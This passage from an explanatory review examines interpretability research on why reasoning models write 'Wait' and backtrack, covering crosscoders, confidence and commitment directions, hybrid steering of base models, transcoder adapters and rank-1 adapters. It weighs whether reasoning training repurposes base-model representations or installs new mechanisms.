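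Models' word choices also fit the guess. *Oops, Wait* measured how likely models were to start a new paragraph with particular words. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the probability of "Wait" averaged 15.4% in traces that ended in right answers and 25.8% in those that ended in wrong ones. For each of four models, the paper also compared the probability of words associated with right answers, such as "Therefore", with that of words associated with wrong ones, such as "Wait". The gap rose with the model's self-reported confidence, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99, although the lowest was not statistically significant. Correlations this high probably come from averages over a few levels of confidence. Even if the relationship is real, it could arise because hard problems both lower confidence and produce more "Wait".

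### Features that raise and lower "wait"

In October 2025, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues studied the same two models as Ward and colleagues. They broke the activations into many smaller parts and looked for those that affect "wait", instead of starting with a behaviour and computing one vector for it.

Their tool was a crosscoder, a small network that describes the activations of two models with one shared list of features:

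$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{B}\mathbf{h}^{B} + W_{\text{enc}}^{R}\mathbf{h}^{R} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \mathbf{h}^{B} \approx W_{\text{dec}}^{B}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}^{B}, \qquad \mathbf{h}^{R} \approx W_{\text{dec}}^{R}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}^{R}$$

The activations $\mathbf{h}^B$ and $\mathbf{h}^R$ come from the base and reasoning models at the same token. The encoder matrices turn them into a list **f** of feature strengths, and ReLU replaces negative strengths with zero. The decoder matrices rebuild each model's activation from **f**. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises active features, so only a few are active at once. Each feature has one direction in the base model and another in the reasoning model. If both are long, the two models share the feature. If the base model's direction is close to zero, the feature belongs only to the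 reasoning model.

Troitskii and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 32,768 features on layer 15. They took 620 reasoning traces, cut each one just before its first "wait", and estimated how setting each feature to zero would change the probability of "wait". They then studied the 50 features that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

The features that promoted "wait" and those that suppressed it both included many shared by the base and finetuned models and some found only in the finetuned model. None of the 50 promoting features was found only in the base model. The suppressing group had more finetuned-only features, which suggests that reasoning training also taught the model when not to write "wait". For example, one suppressing feature was active on full stops at the end of the reasoning, and another on final answers to mathematical problems.

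The shared features are compatible with the idea that finetuning repurposes what the base model already has, but they are weak evidence for it. Most of the crosscoder's features are shared, so almost any selection would include many shared ones. Troitskii and colleagues also warn that crosscoders sometimes put features in the wrong category. The finetuned-only features suggest that finetuning does more than repurpose what was already there.

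Steering the reasoning model with many of the promoting features quickly produced strings such as "WaitWait". The researchers' best guess is that these features just help to write the word "wait". The logit lens rules out this explanation for Ward and colleagues' vector, but the explanation seems to hold for some features at a later layer and right before "wait". The suppressing features had more varied effects, such as making the model express uncertainty or wrap up, though these observations come from a single problem about finding three primes that add up to 100.

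The crosscoder results fit the idea of several signals, because many features affect the probability of "wait" at once. But they don't identify the 2025 vector, since Troitskii and colleagues didn't compare it with their features and looked at the last token before "wait", not at the beginning of the previous sentence. They released the crosscoder's weights, and Ward and colleagues computed a steering vector at every layer, so other researchers could look for features that resemble the layer-15 vector.

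### A confidence direction that steers backtracking

The best evidence for a link with uncertainty is in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, by Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (November 2026). Whenever a model proposed an answer in its reasoning, they appended "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and calculated the average rating from the probabilities of the digits. Their confidence direction is the mean activation for high ratings minus the mean activation for low ratings. For comparison, they computed a commitment direction from the difference between proposals after which the model stopped and those after which it continued.

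Cheng and colleagues tested both directions on 500 answer proposals for each model. They measured how each direction changed the model's stated confidence and the probability that the next word would be a backtracking word. The table gives the difference between the effects of adding and subtracting each direction.

| Model | Backtracking probability, confidence direction | Backtracking probability, commitment direction | Stated confidence, confidence direction | Stated confidence, commitment direction |
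|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.585 | 0.556 | 4.72 | 1.08 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.645 | 0.641 | 4.29 | 1.22 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.744 | 0.814 | 6.09 | 0.56 |

The confidence direction controlled backtracking about as well as the commitment direction, which was fitted for that purpose, but the commitment direction had little effect on stated confidence. The two were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028 in the layers around the best one. A model can therefore have at least two very different directions that trigger backtracking, as the several-signals idea would predict.

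The logit lens also separated the two directions. In Olmo, the confidence direction pointed towards words such as "flawless" at one end and "questionable" at the other. The commitment direction pointed away from "However" and "But" and towards the start of the marker that closes the reasoning. Like the later-layer vectors of Ward and colleagues, the commitment direction seems to act on words much more directly than the confidence direction does.

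Confidence tends to rise as a trace goes on, so the confidence direction might partly encode position in the trace. To check this, Cheng and colleagues rebuilt the direction from high-rated and low-rated proposals at similar points in their traces. This matching removed 83% of the difference in position, but the rebuilt direction kept 89% of the effect on backtracking. Ward and colleagues report no such check, so their vector might also partly encode position.

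The effect also lasted beyond the next word. When Cheng and colleagues kept adding the confidence direction after an answer proposal in the middle of a trace, the rest of the reasoning was on average 1,323 tokens shorter and contained 4.18 fewer proposals. Subtracting it made the reasoning 2,511 tokens longer and added 4.75 proposals. Accuracy changed little in either case.

It is less clear that models rely on this direction when nobody steers them. In Olmo and Qwen, its strength at a proposal correlated with whether the model committed to the answer (0.49 and 0.64). The distilled model showed no correlation, although steering worked there too. Ward and colleagues likewise found that the direction in their own distilled model was good for steering but poor as a probe. Confidence can't be the only signal, since the models sometimes stopped because they had spent a long time on a problem,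 without sounding sure of the answer.

Cheng and colleagues tested only these three reasoning models, so they can't say whether the confidence direction exists before reasoning training. They also didn't compare it with the vector from Llama-3.1-8B, though their method would work well on that vector. One could add the vector to Llama-3.1-8B's activations, append the sentence about confidence and see whether the rating falls. If it fell and the base model still didn't write "Wait", uncertainty would become a much stronger candidate for what the vector represents. If the rating stayed the same in both the base model and the reasoning model, the vector would look more like the commitment direction, which changes what a model does next without changing its confidence rating.

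## What reasoning training adds

Saying that finetuning "repurposes" something in a base model can mean three things. The weakest is the representation claim, that the base model already represents information useful for backtracking, such as whether an argument is going badly. The ability claim is that the base model can already backtrack, and will do so once an experimenter puts it in the right internal state. The strongest is the timing claim, that the base model has all the skills of a reasoning model and training only teaches it when to use them.

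The 2025 steering result supports the representation claim, because the base-derived vector must contain something the reasoning model can use. The same vector fails in the base model, which counts against the ability claim, though some other vector might work there.

Ward and colleagues sometimes go beyond this. In the paper, they suggest that base models may have "latent reasoning capabilities which are unexpressed" until finetuning extracts them. On LessWrong, they take their result as evidence that backtracking "isn't a totally new behavior learned during finetuning". Both claims are about what the base model is able to do, and a base model that never backtracked is poor evidence for them.

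### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base model

A few months later, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) tested the ability and timing claims directly. It used a hybrid in which the base model generates every token, while the reasoning model processes the same text and selects the kind of step to take next. If the hybrid solved as many problems as the reasoning model, that would mean the base model had the skills and lacked only the timing. The method described below comes from the heavily revised ICML 2026 version of the paper.

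They first identified the kinds of step a reasoning model takes. They collected reasoning traces on 12,102 exam questions, about 430,000 sentences in all, and averaged the activations within each sentence. They then trained a small sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each sentence as a mixture of at most three features from a short list. A language model named each feature based on examples. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the list has 15 categories, including "Restating the Question", "Arithmetic Computation" and "Self-Checking", whose sentences typically begin with "Wait" or "Hold on".

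Next, they trained one steering vector per category in the base model. They ran the base model on a reasoning trace and marked each place where its top prediction differed from the reasoning model's token. Suppose the trace runs "so the answer is 27. Wait, that counts 18 twice", the base model's top prediction after "27." is a new line, and the autoencoder labels that position as self-checking. Training would then adjust the self-checking vector to make "Wait" more likely. A small network, trained at the same time, sets how strongly each vector is applied. Steering the base model is more likely to work with these vectors than with a difference of means, because training selects each vector for its effect on that model.

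When the hybrid answers a new question, a classifier based on the reasoning model's activations decides when to apply each vector. The hybrid steered between 5% and 29% of tokens on average, depending on the models and the benchmark. Venhoff and colleagues scored it by the gap recovered, where $A$ is accuracy:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{A_{\text{hybrid}}-A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{reasoning}}-A_{\text{base}}}$$

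A value of 0 means steering did not help, and 1 means the hybrid matched the reasoning model. The measure is unstable when the two models have similar scores. In the October version, one hybrid recovered 81.8% of the gap on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but the gap was only 2.2 percentage points.

### From 91% to 11%

Venhoff and colleagues reported in their October 2025 abstract that hybrids recovered up to 91% of the gap between base and reasoning models. That figure came from Qwen2.5-32B steered by the reasoning model QwQ-32B on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The base model scored 63.4%, the hybrid 84.4% and QwQ 86.4%. They concluded that models acquire most of their reasoning mechanisms in pre-training and that later training teaches them when to use those mechanisms. They suggested that distillation might work the same way.

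The ICML 2026 version of *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* covers nine pairs of models. Hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for the four RL-trained models but only 11% for the four distilled ones. The October version had treated QwQ-32B as RL-trained, but the new version puts it in a separate category because its training mixed the two methods. Venhoff and colleagues still think that RL mainly teaches timing, but they now conclude that distillation installs new mechanisms.

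One of the four distilled pairs is the very pair that Ward and colleagues studied, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. On GSM8K the two versions give very different results for it:

| Version | Base model | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 37.8% | 63.4% | 83.4% | 56% |
| ICML 2026 | 45.6% | 44.0% | 94.3% | −3% |

The 2026 figure is (44.0 − 45.6)/(94.3 − 45.6) = −1.6/48.7, or about −0.03, so the hybrid did slightly worse than the base model. The gap is almost 49 points, so a small denominator can't explain this result. On MATH500, this pair had already recovered only 3.5% of the gap in October, and it recovered 1.2% in 2026.

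A change of method may explain part of the drop on GSM8K. In the October version, the hybrid tried each push at several strengths and kept the token that the reasoning model gave the highest probability, so the reasoning model helped choose the words as well as the timing. In the 2026 version, the small network sets the strength instead. Venhoff and colleagues also switched to a bare question-and-answer prompt to avoid encouraging the base model to reason.

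The October ablations, which remove or scramble one part of the method, also suggest that timing explains only part of the 91%. The October version added a general vector, trained on randomly chosen reasoning traces to capture what they have in common, such as writing in the first person. On MATH500, the Qwen hybrid scored 76.8% with the general vector alone, 77.8% when the categories fired at random, and 77.2% when random vectors replaced the trained ones. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that both the right vectors and the right timing matter, which is fair, since the full method reached 84.4%. But the general vector alone closed 58% of the gap (13.4 of 23 points), and choosing the right behaviour at the right moment closed only about another 30%.

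### Did distillation install something new?

Venhoff and colleagues raise the possibility that their vectors fit distilled models badly, so the 11% figure may reflect the vectors more than the distilled models. During training, the vectors became much better at reproducing the behaviour of RL-trained models than of distilled ones. If training did not yield a vector that produces self-checking in Llama-3.1-8B, the hybrid's failure shows only that one vector at one layer was not enough.

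Two details of the method make this worry more serious. Venhoff and colleagues cut every training trace off at 2,048 tokens, while a related distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, writes about 4,000 tokens per answer on MATH500. The vectors may therefore have been trained mostly on the openings of traces. Most of the steering in the Llama hybrid was also for behaviors other than backtracking. On GSM8K, restating the question and two kinds of calculation made up 62% of the steered positions, and self-checking was not among the three most common categories.

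The comparison between RL and distillation is also uneven because all the RL-trained models descend from Qwen2.5 and the distilled models imitate a much larger teacher. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison by training the same base models on the same data with each method. They used crosscoders, the tool used earlier to sort features for "wait" into shared and finetuned-only ones. Under both methods, the finetuned models shared most features with their base models. But supervised finetuning, which distillation uses, created many features almost exclusive to the finetuned model, while RL created few. This held in two Qwen models and in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

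The two methods also had different side effects. In Qwen2.5-7B, supervised finetuning raised accuracy on MATH500 from 40.0% to 69.2%, and RL raised it to 71.4%. But accuracy on a benchmark of commonsense questions fell from 77.6% to 30.1% after supervised finetuning, and only to 76.1% after RL.

Shi and colleagues also amplified a few features in the base models that were stronger after RL. They tested this only on questions that the base model had got wrong, and it corrected 12.5% to 55.6% of the answers, depending on the model and the benchmark. They infer that the base models already had the necessary knowledge. The inference is shaky, because on a four-option question, switching at random from a wrong answer to one of the other three options would be right a third of the time.

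Other crosscoder studies of supervised finetuning have found both new and reused features. Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, found reasoning features unique to distilled models and used them to steer a model towards overthinking or more incisive thinking. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* concludes that supervised finetuning repurposes features that the base model already has. When its researchers prevented training from changing the features shared by the base and finetuned models, the model did not learn to reason at all. Both results can be true, because finetuning may need the old features and still build something new out of them.

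### Old signals and new outputs

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward et al., 2026) provides the most detailed evidence of such a combination. Its second author, Jake Ward, was also the first author of the backtracking paper. The study compares the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process each token separately, in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

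They first replaced the distilled model's MLPs with the base model's, and the resulting model showed little sign of reasoning. They then trained a small network, called an adapter, beside each MLP to make up the difference between the base and distilled MLPs. Each of the adapters' roughly 229,000 features therefore represents a piece of computation that finetuning added. With the adapters, the model's answers were as long as the distilled model's, and it typically recovered 50–90% of the accuracy gain from finetuning.

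When Hu and colleagues traced what made the model write "Wait", they found a group of 4,812 features that promote words such as "wait" and "hmm", and a group of 811 that are active on the prompt's formatting tokens. The features that promote "wait" took little input from other new features, except those in the formatting group. Most of their remaining input seemed to come from representations the base model already had. Hu and colleagues see this as support for the 2025 finding.

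They then added and removed the two groups and counted "wait" per 1,000 tokens:

| Model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Full adapters | 5.5 |
| Full adapters without either group | 0.5 |
| Mixed model with no adapters | near 0 |
| Mixed model with formatting features only | 0.2 |
| Mixed model with "wait"-promoting features only | 1.5 |
| Mixed model with both groups | 8.2 |

If the distilled Llama works in the same way, steering may have failed in Llama-3.1-8B because the base model has the signal but lacks the features that turn it into "Wait". But Hu and colleagues studied a different base model and did not test whether the 2025 vector feeds into such features.

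Their example also shows that "Wait" may have little to do with finding a mistake. The model had correctly solved a problem, getting 70, but its most likely next word was still "Wait". The proposed answer didn't meaningfully contribute to that prediction, and none of the new features involved seemed to check the answer or express uncertainty. The method does not break down the base model's own features, so those might still represent uncertainty.

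Hesitation also accounts for only part of what distillation adds. Removing both groups shortened answers by more than half, but accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on AIME 2025. In a sample of 7,000 new features, a language model classified 8.6% as related to reasoning and 37% as related to technical subject matter. This measure is rough, but it is evidence against the timing claim for this model, because knowing mathematics better is different from knowing when to use old skills.

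### Small changes with large effects

If a very small change can turn an ordinary model into a reasoning model, most of what reasoning requires was probably there already. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, tested how small the change can be. They restricted finetuning to a rank-1 adapter, which changes a weight matrix $W$ in the simplest possible way:

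$$W'\mathbf{x} = W\mathbf{x} + (\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{b}$$

The adapter measures how far the input **x** points along one direction **a**, and adds that much of another direction **b** to the output. Training changes only **a** and **b**. Across all layers, the adapters had less than 0.03% as many trainable parameters as the model.

Ward, Riechers and Shai trained the adapters on 1,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1 and compared them with full finetuning, which updates every weight. On a version of AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 23.3% to 50.0% with the adapters and to 60.0% with full finetuning, so the adapters recovered 73% of the gain from full finetuning. They recovered 86% on MATH500 and 90% on a set of graduate-level science questions.

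The starting model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, had already had a good deal of training after pre-training, so these figures are weaker evidence about true base models. A small change could also do more than alter timing. A rank-1 adapter would be enough to connect an old signal to a new behaviour, with **a** as a direction that the base model already uses and **b** as a push towards "Wait". The result therefore fits the representation claim at least as well as the ability claim.

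It also makes the failure of the Llama hybrid harder to interpret. Both experiments were attempts to reproduce what a model learns from R1's reasoning, but the adapters could change every layer, while the hybrid intervened at only one. The models also differed in size and earlier training. Any of these differences could explain why the adapters worked and the hybrid did not.

RL can achieve a lot with even simpler changes. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) froze all of a model's weights and used RL to train only a steering vector, added at every token. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a single vector at the last layer closed more than half the gap to full RL training. The vector mostly made the model begin its answer with "To", and adding "To" to the prompt gave about three quarters of the same gain. The effect was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the favoured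 opening word was "Step". A large gain in accuracy can therefore come from a better opening, without any new skill or backtracking.

Sinii and colleagues also moved vectors between related models. Vectors trained in the base Llama-3.1-8B gave the Instruct model 74% of the benefit it got from its own vectors, but vectors trained in the Instruct model gave the base model only 28%. The asymmetry was similar in two sizes of Qwen2.5. This resembles the backtracking result, in which a vector derived from the base model worked in the finetuned model. However, Sinii and colleagues' vectors improve accuracy in general, and the Instruct models are not reasoning models.

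### Can RL go beyond the base model?

Researchers also disagree about whether long RL training produces solutions that the base model could never have found. They usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is right. If each answer to a problem has probability *p* of being right, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A base model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries (its pass@256). If RL raises the single-try success rate to 50%, pass@256 rises only to nearly 100%. *Limit-of-RLVR*, a study summarised in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), found this pattern in standard RL training, and sometimes the RL-trained model did worse than its base model when both were given many tries. One reason is that RL can't reward right answers that the model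 never samples.

The curriculum paper argues that a suitable sequence of training problems can overcome this limit. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) also argues that RL creates new capabilities, because a model can perfect simple steps it sometimes gets right and then combine them into solutions it could not previously find.

Distillation does not have the same limit, because the teacher supplies right answers that the student might never have sampled. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B could therefore have learned something new even if RL only sharpens existing abilities. Researchers disagree about what supervised finetuning teaches. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites work in which as few as ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning, which suggests that models learn the format more than the substance. It also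 cites evidence that models trained on written-out reasoning can combine simple skills to solve harder problems than those in their training data.

### "Rather than learn new capabilities from scratch"

In their abstract, Ward and colleagues conclude that reasoning models repurpose what the base model represents "rather than learn new capabilities from scratch". For the distilled model they studied, the evidence supports only the narrower claim that the model did not learn to backtrack from scratch, since its backtracking can draw on information that Llama-3.1-8B already represents. The adapters in the Qwen model show how finetuning could use such information.

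The distilled model seems to have learned from R1 how to turn the signal into "Wait" and a fresh attempt. Neither the steering experiment nor the hybrid gives reason to believe that the base model could already do this, though both could have missed such an ability. The evidence therefore does not support the stronger reading that the distilled model gained no new capability. The paper's own conclusion, that finetuning may reuse old representations "rather than learning the entire mechanism from scratch", is better worded because it allows for a partly new mechanism.
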